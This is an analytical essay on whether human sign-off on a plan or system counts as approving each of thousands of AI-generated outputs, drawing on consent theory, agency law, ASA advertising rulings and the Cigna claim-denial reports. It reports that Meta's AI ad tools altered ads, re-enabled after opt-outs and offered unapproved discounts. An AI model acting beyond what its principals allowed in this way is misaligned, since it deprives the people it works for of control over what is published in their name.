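# What counts as meaningful human approval when AI produces thousands of variants

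## What approval is and why volume strains it

Human approval is a common safeguard on the use of artificial intelligence. A person with the power to refuse judges something an AI system has made or proposes to do and decides whether it may go ahead. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) observe in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that most major frameworks for governing AI treat this general kind of human oversight as indispensable. Approval is simplest when output comes slowly enough for someone to read it. But a model can now produce thousands of finished outputs, or variants, from a single instruction, and the person who approved the instruction may read almost none of them.

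Suppose a US broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for itself and its customers, wants to advertise an investment fund. A registered principal, who is a licensed supervisor, must currently approve most advertising to retail investors before the firm uses it. The principal reads the campaign plan and signs it. A model then writes 10,000 advertisements, each for a slightly different audience. Of these, 200 are misleading, but nobody at the firm knows which ones. One implies that last year's return will recur, and another leaves out the fees. Did the principal approve these 200 advertisements by signing the plan?

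Whether the principal approved these advertisements depends partly on what the approval is for. The principal signed for the campaign they make up, but never saw them. People want approval to stop bad outputs before they do harm, to leave a record so that an examiner can later establish who decided what, and to make somebody answerable for the result. A signature on the campaign plan records the decision equally well for ten advertisements or 10,000, and it gives an angry investor someone to hold responsible, but it stops none of the 200 bad ones.

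In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main objective of oversight. They also report critics' worry that oversight may merely lend legitimacy to imperfect systems. An approval process that produces a record but filters nothing out can easily have that effect.

### Four conditions

An approval works as a filter only if the approver knows and understands the relevant facts and can refuse, and a refusal changes what the firm releases.

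Knowing something is different from understanding it. In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, the philosophers Bromwich and Millum separate two requirements for consent, disclosure and understanding. The principal may have the fund's whole performance history on file and still not notice that the chart in an advertisement begins at the bottom of a market crash. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that a free and competent decision is not enough, because the person who consents must also understand what she is authorizing. AI agents that work on a user's computer often ask permission before running a command, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt for "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but a user who approves it authorizes any code inside the script without knowing what that code does.

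The power to refuse has a counterpart in law. The British provisions on law-enforcement data headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) count a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, in wording fully in force since February 2026. For employers who recruit with AI, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* gives a working version of the test, under which a human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. Timing matters as much as authority, because a principal who can object only after the advertisements have run can complain about them but can no longer refuse them.

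Refusal must also make a difference. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where everyone disregards what the overseer does. If the sales department can send out a refused advertisement under another heading, the principal has only a pseudo-option. People seem to notice this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. This doesn't establish that they knew less, but approvers who think their decision has little effect on the outcome have little reason to read closely.

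Sterz and colleagues also list four conditions, but divide them differently. Their "epistemic access" covers both knowing and understanding, and their "causal power" covers refusal and its effect. They add fitting intentions (the overseer wants to reduce the risk) and self-control, which includes the ability to keep paying attention. Their example is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that any normal mind would wander.

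Much of the damage that volume does to approval comes from declining attention. Reviewing 10,000 advertisements at two minutes each would take the principal 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks, and nobody should expect the principal to read as carefully in the last week as in the first. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents and found that their approvals rose over time while their comments fell by 28%. Trust alone would have raised approvals without making inspection less careful, so the drop in comments suggests that attention declined, although the paper cannot fully rule out that the reviewers had correctly learned to trust the code. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identified this "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability when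 they responded to a US government consultation.

Some people stop reading approval prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 105 of its 290 reports at least partly to user review. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, so they still had the power to refuse but no occasion to use it. The alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

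A better model would solve this only if quality improved faster than quantity grew. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) calculates that if a review agency's applications triple while better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. For the fund, if 2% of 10,000 advertisements are misleading, that makes 200, while 1% of 30,000 makes 300. The paper adds that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare faults, so the 300 may also be harder to catch.

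### Approving a kind and approving a thing

A principal who cannot read everything can instead approve something more general, such as "whatever advertisement fits the brief". Philosophers have long studied the difference between a general attitude and an attitude to a particular thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* presents W. V. Quine's 1956 example, "Ralph believes that someone is a spy". This can mean that Ralph believes there are spies, or that there is a particular person whom he believes to be a spy. The FBI would want to talk to Ralph only in the second case. The general belief is de dicto, roughly "about what is said", and the belief about the person is de re, "about the thing".

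Approval has the same ambiguity:

- De dicto: the principal approves that, for every advertisement x, if x fits the brief, x may run.
- De re: for every advertisement x that fits the brief, the principal approves that x may run.

The two sentences differ only in the position of "every advertisement". In the de dicto sentence, the phrase is part of what the principal approves, so one act of approval is enough, even before any advertisement exists. In the de re sentence, the phrase falls outside what is approved, so each advertisement needs its own approval.

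The de dicto sentence does not in general imply the de re one. The Encyclopedia's entry gives the example of Sally, who concludes on purely general grounds that exactly one person is at Disneyland and that whoever is there is happy. That person is Bill, but Sally has never come across him in any way that bears on this, and it would be odd to say that she believes of Bill that he is happy. Brenda, who has watched Bill's delight from her hotel room, does believe it of him. Some philosophers allow the inference anyway, for any description that picks somebody out, but according to the entry this fits badly with the evident difference between Sally's state of mind and Brenda's. David Kaplan proposed in 1969 that a de re belief requires a suitably vivid name for the person. The principal who signs the campaign plan has no such name for advertisement number 7,214, and is in the same position towards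 it as Sally is towards Bill.

General approval still has value. People permit kinds of action all the time and could hardly live otherwise. Manson, in *The Scope of Consent*, argues that all consent works this way. If A lends B a camera, A doesn't know which pictures B will take, and B doesn't need to ask before each one. Manson calls such permission "open-but-bounded". A request for five red apples, for example, leaves open which red apples but excludes green ones. Similarly, people who give samples to a biobank, a store of biological material for research, can permit studies that nobody has yet thought of without permitting the sale of their data. On this view, a person can permit an act that has a certain feature without having agreed to that feature.

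A registered principal who approves 10,000 advertisements is acting as an official, unlike A, who permitted the pictures by lending out a camera. The principal's approval resembles the "building consent" that an official gives to new houses, which Manson sets aside as a different sort of consent. A private person may consent for good reasons, bad reasons or on a whim, but an official must find out whether the plans meet the criteria before deciding. For the principal, the interests at stake belong to the investors who will read the advertisements. A person can permit things nobody has looked at, but the principal can find that an unseen advertisement is not misleading only if something connects it to what the principal examined.

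Whether the principal approved the 200 misleading advertisements depends on how the brief is worded. If it demands that advertisements be fair, the 200 do not fit it, and the principal never approved them, even de dicto. They ran because nobody checked them against the brief. If it says only "friendly tone, mention the five-year return", the 200 may fit, and the principal has approved a kind that includes misleading advertisements. A careful brief can keep the principal from approving misleading advertisements, but it does not protect investors unless someone checks the advertisements against it.

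A proviso such as "approved, provided nothing is misleading" helps less than it seems to. In *Conditional Consent*, Chadha distinguishes a condition that limits what a consent covers from a condition that decides whether there is any consent at all. If the proviso is a limit, 9,800 advertisements are approved and 200 are not, but no one can tell which. If it is a precondition, one misleading advertisement undoes the approval of all 10,000. The principal might instead openly accept the risk. According to *Intention and sexual consent* (2017), a person can consent to a gamble without intending every feature of what she consents to. That seems right when she is gambling with what is hers, but a principal who knowingly lets the misleading 2% through is risking other people's savings.

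### The transfer question

When a person has approved something more general than an output, when does that support the claim that they approved a particular output that came from it? The step from the first approval to the second is the transfer. Responsibility is a separate matter, because a firm may have to answer for an advertisement that nobody approved, for instance where the law finds that whoever wrote it had authority to act for the firm.

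X, the object of approval, is whatever the approver actually judged. At the broker-dealer it could be any of six things:

- An output: the principal reads one finished advertisement and passes or refuses it.
- A template: the principal reads a fixed text with slots, which the model fills differently each time.
- A sample: the principal reads some of the advertisements in order to judge the batch.
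- An objective: the principal approves what the model is to increase, such as clicks or sales, and the constraints on how.
- A system with limits: the principal approves the model together with automatic checks that can block what it produces.
- An AI reviewer: the principal approves a second model, which judges the advertisements in a person's place or before a person does.

When a person approves a single output, the approval applies directly to that output. When they approve something else, such as a sample or an objective, there must be a reason to extend that approval to the outputs it is meant to cover. For a sample the reason is mostly statistical, while an objective needs a different kind of reason.

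### Meaningful human control

A well-developed theory from the debate on autonomous weapons holds that people can keep control of a system without judging each thing it does. Some critics in that debate held that a human must take a "near-time decision" before every attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that the kind of control that matters for moral responsibility can instead work at a distance and through machinery, provided that two necessary conditions hold.

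They call one of them tracking. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that if the reasons or facts had been different, it would have behaved differently. Their example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake but turned out to be detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. An advertising model's first hundred advertisements might look flawless, but it could fail in the same way if it had learned to avoid the word "guaranteed" and went on promising safe returns in other words.

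The other condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who helps design or use it. That person must be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them accountable for what it does. Suppose the model's developers know that it exaggerates but think the principal is responsible for the advertising, while the principal accepts responsibility but overestimates what the model can do. Then nobody meets the condition, even if everyone has signed off.

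Tracking adds to the four conditions, which concern a person at the moment of deciding, by covering what the system does afterwards. If the principal decided tomorrow that no advertisement should mention last year's return, a system that met this condition would leave it out of the next thousand. Tracking can also cover faults that appear only across many outputs. Baum and colleagues describe an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them fall on students, whom the head is committed to supervising. Similarly, 10,000 honest advertisements might together steer retired people towards the riskiest fund. A principal who read and approved every one, with all four conditions met, could miss this. Baum and colleagues conclude that, before the system acts, the person in charge should set out its purposes, its limits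 and when it must refer a decision back to a human, and should revise these after inspecting what it did.

Meaningful human control is too weak a standard to replace approval, though. It can be met even if nobody had the chance to refuse any particular output. The reasons the system tracks need not be the approver's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count, so a model that faithfully followed the head of sales might qualify. The reasons need not be good ones either. The two philosophers accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control. By the same logic, a firm that wants misleading advertisements and gets them from a model has that model under meaningful human control. They also require only a reasonable threshold of reliability, which depends on the purpose, so a model that respects the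 principal's reasons 98% of the time could well pass. Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the framework also deliberately leaves open whether someone must have an expert's grasp of a system's inner logic or need only know how it usually behaves.

Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often fail to settle a choice, as when someone has to pick between a career in law and one as a clarinettist, and neither is better but they aren't equally good. The same can happen on a smaller scale in advertising, where there may be a blunter and a fuller way to describe a fund's risk, both honest, and the principal's reasons favour neither. Even a model that tracks those reasons perfectly has to print one version, and the principal will not have made that choice.

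## Being responsible for an output without having approved it

The firm will probably be responsible for whichever version the model prints. Companies are often responsible for things that none of their staff approved, and British advertising regulation has several recent examples. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK advertising industry's self-regulatory body, applies a rulebook called the CAP Code. Some of its rulings concern advertisements that software assembled, or that another business made without telling the company whose products it was advertising.

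### Rulings on automated advertisements

In March 2023 the ASA ruled against the clothing brand Stripe & Stare, which had advertised through Google's Performance Max, a system that assembles and places advertisements automatically. The advertisement ran on a gaming website and showed a model with an unbuttoned top. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the system had picked the image itself from the inner pages of the brand's website. *AI and Deepfakes*, the ASA's guidance note for advertisers, explains that the image presented the woman as a stereotypical sexual object, which the product did not require. The brand was still "primarily responsible", although Google's tools had produced the advertisement. Presumably somebody at the brand had approved the photograph for its own website, but not for an advertisement on a gaming site.

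A Google advertisement for Phlo, an online clinic, carried the headline "Weight loss Injections", although the CAP Code forbids advertising prescription-only medicines to the public. Phlo told the ASA that an automated format had generated the headline from the user's search terms and that the phrase had been included inadvertently. Google said that the format takes its headlines from the advertiser's own website and that advertisers choose whether to use it. In July 2025 the ASA ruled that the advertisement breached the Code, without deciding where the headline came from.

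The ASA's December 2025 ruling on the clothing retailer Superdry also involved automation, but Superdry did not use it as a defence. Its advertisement promised "Sustainable Style". Superdry told the ASA that people who clicked on the advertisement landed on different pages of its website because it was an "automated, goal-based" Performance Max advertisement. It defended the claim by arguing that consumers would take "Sustainable Style" to cover products that were stylish, sustainable or both, and that the company held certificates for the sustainable ones. It also conceded that it had produced the advertisement in error, because information on the full life cycle of its products was not public. The ASA ruled that "sustainable", without qualification, was an absolute claim and that Superdry lacked the evidence for it.

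Lewis Silkin reads the Superdry ruling as underscoring that automation does not reduce an advertiser's responsibility, and writes that the ASA "again emphasised" the point in Phlo's case. That is the ASA's position, but the reasoning in these two rulings doesn't mention automation. The Stripe & Stare ruling and the ASA's own guidance are better authorities for it. The Superdry and Phlo rulings are consistent with a rule that how an advertisement came about makes no difference, though nobody in Superdry's case had argued otherwise.

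Golden Vape, which sells e-cigarette products, had even less to do with the advertisement for which it was held responsible. The CAP Code bars advertisements for unlicensed nicotine e-cigarettes from paid online space aimed at the public. Golden Vape said it had never advertised on Google or anywhere else, but it had listed its products on eBay, whose user agreement required sellers to let third parties use their listings for advertising. Sellers could not opt out, and eBay did not tell them when a partner advertised their goods. One partner, Shoparade.uk, turned a listing into a Google advertisement. In its 2025 ruling, the ASA accepted that Shoparade had created the advertisement alone and without Golden Vape's knowledge, but held that Golden Vape, "as the marketer", was still responsible for ensuring that its advertisements complied.

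The ASA held Golden Vape responsible because it was the marketer. It described eBay's terms but did not argue that Golden Vape had agreed to such advertisements by accepting them. Golden Vape's position as the marketer was the stronger basis, because a seller who cannot opt out and never hears about the advertisement has given at most a very general permission. The ASA welcomed Golden Vape's request that Shoparade take the advertisement down, but still found a breach.

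A company can be responsible for an output it didn't approve even when no software is involved. DWF (2023), another law firm, describes a ruling about an influencer who had agreed with Accor, the owner of The Savoy hotel, to post on Instagram in exchange for hotel stays. She also posted about the hotel on TikTok, which the agreement did not cover. The Savoy had neither paid for that post nor approved it, but the ASA treated it as marketing because it was so closely connected with the Instagram advertisement and the continuing agreement. The post breached the Code because it didn't make clear that it was an advertisement.

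### Meta's automatic edits

The same issue arises between advertisers and the platforms that run their ads. In 2025 True Classic, a clothing brand that usually targets men aged 30 to 45, had a successful ad on Meta's platforms showing a young man in a matching fleece set. Its head of marketing said that Meta replaced him with an AI-generated grandmother. The altered ad ran for several days until customers told the company about it, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta Advantage+ is forcing unwanted AI creative on brands* (2026), which draws on reporting by Business Insider. Advertisers also said that Meta's settings had turned on automatically after the brands had explicitly opted out.

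Other advertisers have similar complaints. *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026) quotes Susan Harangi of the agency Edge Marketing, who said that Meta applies a number of AI changes unless the agency opts out, and can later apply new ones to advertisements already running. *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the tools offered customers discounts even when the advertiser had turned promotions off. A discount is more serious than an odd picture because customers may expect the company to honour it.

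The Next Web's *Meta is pushing brands onto its AI ad tools* sums up Meta's reply to complaints about AI-altered advertisements as "that's your problem". Meta's developer documentation, *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, is more specific and makes advertisers "responsible for previewing" AI-generated material before they publish it. For AI-written text, this preview can amount to real approval. If an advertiser opts in while creating an advertisement, the advertisement is paused by default. The advertiser can read the suggested texts and must then switch it on.

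The preview is weaker for AI-generated backgrounds. It shows only the mobile feed placement, and the advertiser sees a stock preview if a live one isn't ready. Meta then delivers whichever version the audience is most likely to respond to, a criterion that can favour misleading advertisements. A preview also can't help with a change made after launch, like the one Harangi described. Her account differs from the January 2025 documentation, which presents these features as opt-in. The two may describe different times, or different tools for placing advertisements.

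Meta's earlier terms already made advertisers, not Meta, responsible for how they used the output of AI tools that they "may choose to use" at their "sole discretion" (Rijo, 2026, *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, citing a report by Trishla Ostwal in the trade magazine Adweek). In October 2026 Meta proposed a new section of its Commercial Terms, headed "AI Features", which would have made advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever these features created or changed, even when Meta itself had switched them on. Advertisers would have accepted the section by continuing to advertise after it took effect.

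It never took effect. Meta had planned to introduce the terms on 30 October but moved the date back by three weeks (Rijo, 2026, *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints*). It then announced a longer delay (Reuters, 2026, *Meta delays indefinitely its rollout of new commercial terms after publishers’ concerns*), and on 5 November it paused the changes altogether and removed the preview of them (Tameez, 2026, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*). The protests were mostly about a different clause, which publishers feared would let Meta take content from their websites. Meta's existing terms remain in force, and since the pause also covers its separate terms for AI-generated advertising, the wording about choice presumably still applies.

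Under that wording, an advertiser has at least approved a tool that it could have declined to use, though it may have no idea what the tool will produce. Under the proposed section, the advertiser might have approved nothing more specific than advertising on Facebook.

### Authority and ratification

Agency law governs when one person's act counts as another's. The person represented is called the "principal", which in the fund example is the broker-dealer. The registered principal, despite the title, is one of the people who act for the broker-dealer. An agent can bind the firm through actual authority, apparent authority or ratification.

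Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, an agent has actual authority if she reasonably believes, from what the firm has conveyed to her, that the firm wants her to act as she does. Suppose the firm hires a human copywriter and tells her to follow the advertising rules. If she writes that last year's return will recur, she lacks actual authority for that claim because she can't reasonably believe the firm wants it. If the firm told her only to sound friendly and mention the five-year return, and had let similar claims pass before, she has a better case that she had actual authority.

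Apparent authority depends on what outsiders reasonably believe. An investor who reads the copywriter's advertisement on the firm's official account will naturally assume that the copywriter is authorized to speak for the firm, and the firm created that impression by giving her the account. Her promise may therefore bind the firm even if it had privately told her never to make one. The rule protects the investor, who cannot see the firm's internal instructions, and it would make little sense if a firm could be bound only by what it had approved.

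A firm ratifies an act when it adopts, after the fact, something its agent had no authority to do. The law then treats the agent as having had authority all along. A firm can ratify by conduct, for example by keeping the proceeds of a deal it could have rejected. But under the Restatement, a ratification does not bind a firm that didn't know the material facts and was unaware that it didn't know them. Ratifying means choosing to adopt a particular act, and a firm that doesn't know what the agent did hasn't made that choice. Without the rule, an agent could also get a bad deal ratified by keeping quiet about its worst parts.

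A registered principal who congratulates the marketing team on a month of strong sales doesn't ratify the advertisement that left out the fees, because the principal has never heard of it. If an investor then sends in a screenshot and the firm leaves the advertisement running, the firm may well have ratified it. Similarly, True Classic could not have ratified the grandmother while it didn't know about her, but it could have done so by keeping her after its customers mentioned her.

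The requirement of knowledge has a limit. A firm that adopts something it knows it hasn't read may have accepted the risk of whatever it contains. If the principal signs a statement at the end of the month adopting all 10,000 advertisements unread, a court could hold the firm to that. The firm would then bear the consequences of the 200 misleading ones, even though nobody had judged whether any of them was fair.

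All this applies more easily to the copywriter than to the model. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. Courts also have no settled way to determine what a model reasonably believed about the firm's wishes.

### Contracts that no person reviewed

American contract law deals with part of this problem by statute. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, has been adopted by every US state except New York. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start or respond to a transaction without a person's review. Under section 14, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what the programs did or reviewed the resulting terms. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

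So the Act makes the contract binding because someone decided to use the program, without any fiction that a person read or approved the terms. Section 14 settles only whether a contract exists. Ordinary law governs the contract's content, and the section has no bearing on whether an advertisement is misleading.

Sometimes a court also needs to establish what a party knew, which is harder if a program did the trading. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded using software written largely by Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors. Boonen had set the software to offer the currency ether at ten bitcoin per unit whenever it found too few other orders to work out a price. The market price at the time was about 0.04 bitcoin.

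In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some passwords, which cut part of its system off from outside price data. Few orders were left on the exchange. Quoine's software then classified some customers as having too little collateral for their loans, and bought ether on their behalf at the best price on offer. These orders had no price limit, so the software accepted B2C2's offer at about 250 times the market rate. No one on either side decided on these trades as they took place. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

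Quoine argued that the trades were based on a mistake and that B2C2 could not enforce them. The argument depended largely on whether B2C2 had known of the mistake. The majority considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place. They asked whether he had known that only someone who was mistaken would ever accept the offer, and whether he had meant to profit from that. They found that he had not, and that Quoine had broken the contract. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have considered what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

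The majority looked at Boonen's earlier state of mind because his deterministic software would do only what he had programmed it to do. It did not find that he had approved the trades, but he had chosen the price of ten bitcoin himself, even if he had no idea when anyone would pay it. An AI model that writes advertisements is different, since neither the people who trained it nor the marketer who wrote the instruction chose the sentence that leaves out the fund's fees. Their state of mind may show whether they knew that some advertisements would be misleading, but it can't show that they had this one in mind.

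### From liability to authorization

It is tempting to argue that if a firm is liable for an advertisement, it must have authorized it. Written out in full for advertisement number 7,214, the argument would run:

1. The firm is liable for advertisement 7,214.
2. A firm is liable only for advertisements that it authorized.
3. A firm authorizes an advertisement only if a person there approves it.
4. Therefore, a person at the firm approved advertisement 7,214.

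The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

The first premise may well be true. But it concerns the firm, and it doesn't follow that the registered principal who signed the campaign plan is personally liable too.

The second premise is false. Golden Vape was responsible under the CAP Code for an advertisement it had neither authorized nor known about. Courts have reached similar results without any technology. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival bus and caused an accident. The company had not authorized this, and it had given its drivers printed instructions not to race or obstruct other buses. It was still liable, because the driver had been doing the job it employed him to do.

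Golden Vape argued that it was not liable because it had authorized nothing. This defence assumes that companies are liable only for what they authorize. A regulator who infers approval from liability makes the same false assumption.

Someone might defend a weaker version of the second premise, on which a firm is liable only if it authorized something that led to the advertisement. This fits the cases much better, since Stripe & Stare chose to use Performance Max, Golden Vape listed its products on eBay, and the bus company hired the driver. But the conclusion no longer follows. Golden Vape's agreement to list its products on eBay doesn't show whether it approved Shoparade's advertisement unless there is some further reason to think the approval transfers, and liability doesn't provide one.

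The third premise also fails, at least if "authorize" is used in its legal sense. Under section 14, a firm can be bound by a contract that no individual reviewed. A company that runs a program has authorized it to act, perhaps within wide limits, but this doesn't mean that a person has judged each result.

A contract such as Meta's proposed terms doesn't establish approval either. An advertiser that agrees to be "solely responsible" for changes to its advertisements has agreed to bear the cost of those changes, just as an insurer agrees to bear the cost of a house fire without authorizing the fire. When a company assures a regulator that it accepts full responsibility for everything its AI produces, the regulator learns who will answer for a bad output but still needs to ask whether anybody could have stopped it.

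### The case for strict responsibility

Strict responsibility means answering for a harmful output whether or not anyone was careless. It may look unfair to a firm that could not have read everything its model wrote. The main argument for it is that it gives the firm a reason to take care in other ways.

Suppose each misleading advertisement for the fund costs investors $1,000. The 200 misleading ones then do $200,000 of harm, an average of $20 for each of the 10,000 advertisements. If each advertisement earns the firm $15, a firm that has to pay for the harm loses an average of $5 per advertisement. Now suppose an automatic check costs $3 per advertisement and catches three quarters of the misleading ones. The average harm falls to $5, and the firm makes about $7 per advertisement. It will buy the check even if no regulator requires it. If no such check exists, it will run fewer advertisements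 or none.

If the firm instead had to pay only for losses caused by advertisements that a person had approved, its cheapest option would be to make sure nobody read any of them. The firm would keep its $15, investors would lose $20, and a firm that employed reviewers would be worse off than one that did not.

A rule based on negligence would be better than that, but it also has a gap. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that someone liable only for carelessness has no reason to limit how much they do, as long as they do it carefully. If a court accepted that no reasonable firm could read 10,000 advertisements, a firm that had taken the usual precautions could run 30,000, and investors would bear the additional harm. Under strict liability, the firm has to count that harm among its own costs. This is a considerable advantage, because volume is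 the main difficulty with AI output.

Advertisers seem to take more care when they expect to answer for the result. Phlo stopped using the automated format and tightened its internal review. Snag Tights, a clothing company, asked Meta to turn off AI testing on its account after several mishaps and was looking to move some of its advertising elsewhere, according to Marketing Brew (2026). These examples don't isolate the effect of legal responsibility, since embarrassment and lost sales also give companies a reason to take care. Phlo withdrew the advertisements before the ASA began its investigation. But the examples show that a company can deal with outputs it never approved by choosing different tools, restricting what those tools may do and withdrawing what goes wrong.

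The argument is weaker where the responsible party can do very little. Golden Vape could ask Shoparade to remove an advertisement it had heard about, but it might have had to leave eBay to prevent the next one. Shoparade wrote the advertisement and could have checked it far more easily. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. The ASA gave instructions to both companies in the Golden Vape ruling, and in Stripe & Stare it called the advertiser "primarily" responsible, which allows others to share responsibility. Meta's proposed wording, "solely", would have ruled that out, at least between Meta and its advertisers. Yet Meta decides which features are on by default and whether an advertiser sees a change before customers do. If advertisers carried all the risk of those decisions, Meta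 would have less reason to make them carefully.

The incentive also depends on the firm having something to lose. The ASA cannot impose fines. It usually orders that the advertisement must not appear again, which is a small burden if a model can write a replacement in seconds. Bad publicity may hurt a well-known brand more than the order does. A firm that is about to close, or that expects nobody to notice the 200 misleading advertisements among the 10,000, has less to fear from either.

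Strict responsibility is easier to justify for the firm than for the employee who signs. The broker-dealer can buy a better model, pay for checks, hire more reviewers or run fewer advertisements. A registered principal who had to answer personally for all 200 might be unable to do any of these. With 333 hours of reading to do and a launch date next week, the principal could refuse the whole campaign or sign it and hope nothing was wrong.

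## Approving every output individually

The principal's third choice is to read every advertisement before it runs. This seems like the safest standard because, if the principal judges each advertisement, the firm releases exactly what the principal approved and doesn't have to extend that approval to advertisements the principal hasn't seen. But a record of 10,000 individual approvals doesn't show whether the principal judged each advertisement or only clicked to approve it.

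Reading 10,000 advertisements at two minutes each takes 333 hours. Nine people reading full time could finish in a week. At $60 an hour, the review would cost the firm $20,000, or $2 per advertisement, which is affordable if each advertisement earns $15. If the model writes another 10,000 every day, the firm would need 42 people reading eight hours a day. The firm could keep up more cheaply by having reviewers read faster. At 1.2 seconds each, one principal could get through all 10,000 in three hours and 20 minutes, but adults read about four words a second, so that is only enough time to read a short headline.

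### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. At Cigna, a process called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those that Cigna thought justified the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to a doctor for denial. Former employees said that the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

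According to Cigna's records, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. Reviewing each for two minutes would have taken more than 4,000 hours, about twelve times what a full-time employee works in that period.

People at Cigna did make a considered decision about the list. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage. An internal presentation estimated that with this change Cigna would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test. If the former employees are right, the real decision was to adopt this rule, and the doctors' signatures only made each denial look like an individual judgment.

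A rule like this may be sensible, but it can't account for what is in a patient's file. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a blood test because his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, which the test confirmed. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. ProPublica found a document in which Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

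Cigna replied that the story was "riddled with factual errors". It said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the review happens after treatment, and that 94% of the claims are paid automatically. A doctor whose claim fails can resubmit it with an updated code. Cigna also said that PxDx only matches codes, without algorithms or artificial intelligence, and that medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match.

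Most of Cigna's reply concerns how much harm the process does, and it is compatible with ProPublica's numbers. If the 94% held for those two months, the 300,000 denials would be the remaining 6% of five million claims. The reply gives no figure for how long a doctor spends on a denial. Whether PxDx counts as AI makes little difference here, because a doctor who signs without looking adds nothing, whether the denials come from a simple list or a sophisticated model.

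Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether a treatment was necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors complied because they were the ones using PxDx. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected that interpretation, writing that it would allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He was ruling on whether the lawsuit could continue and did not decide whether the patients' account was true. He also dismissed several of their claims, including those of three plaintiffs whose bills, according to Cigna, had never gone through PxDx.

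In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in August 2026. In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they proposed that the plaintiffs apply on 29 October to represent everyone affected, and that most remaining motions be filed by May 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027.

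In California, Senate Bill 1120, the "Physicians Make Decisions Act", took effect in January 2025, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its software only matches codes. The tool may not deny care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances.

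The law specifies what the reviewer must consider but sets no minimum time. That seems right, because some cases are obvious and a doctor could meet a two-minute minimum by leaving the file open without reading it. But it makes violations hard to prove, since a signature looks the same whether or not the doctor considered the patient's history.

### Missing what is rare

Even a principal who reads every advertisement properly may miss some of the misleading ones, because only one in 50 is misleading and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed the target 7% of the time when it was present in half of the trials, and 30% of the time when it was present in 1% of them.

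If, for example, the principal missed 30% of the 200 misleading advertisements, they would refuse 140 and approve 60. If they refused nothing else, 9,860 advertisements would run, and 0.6% of them would be misleading. With the earlier figures, the average harm would fall from $20 to $6 per advertisement, and the firm would make about $7 per advertisement after paying $2 for the review, about the same as with the automatic check. Even an imperfect review can therefore be worth paying for, but the principal would still have individually approved 60 misleading advertisements.

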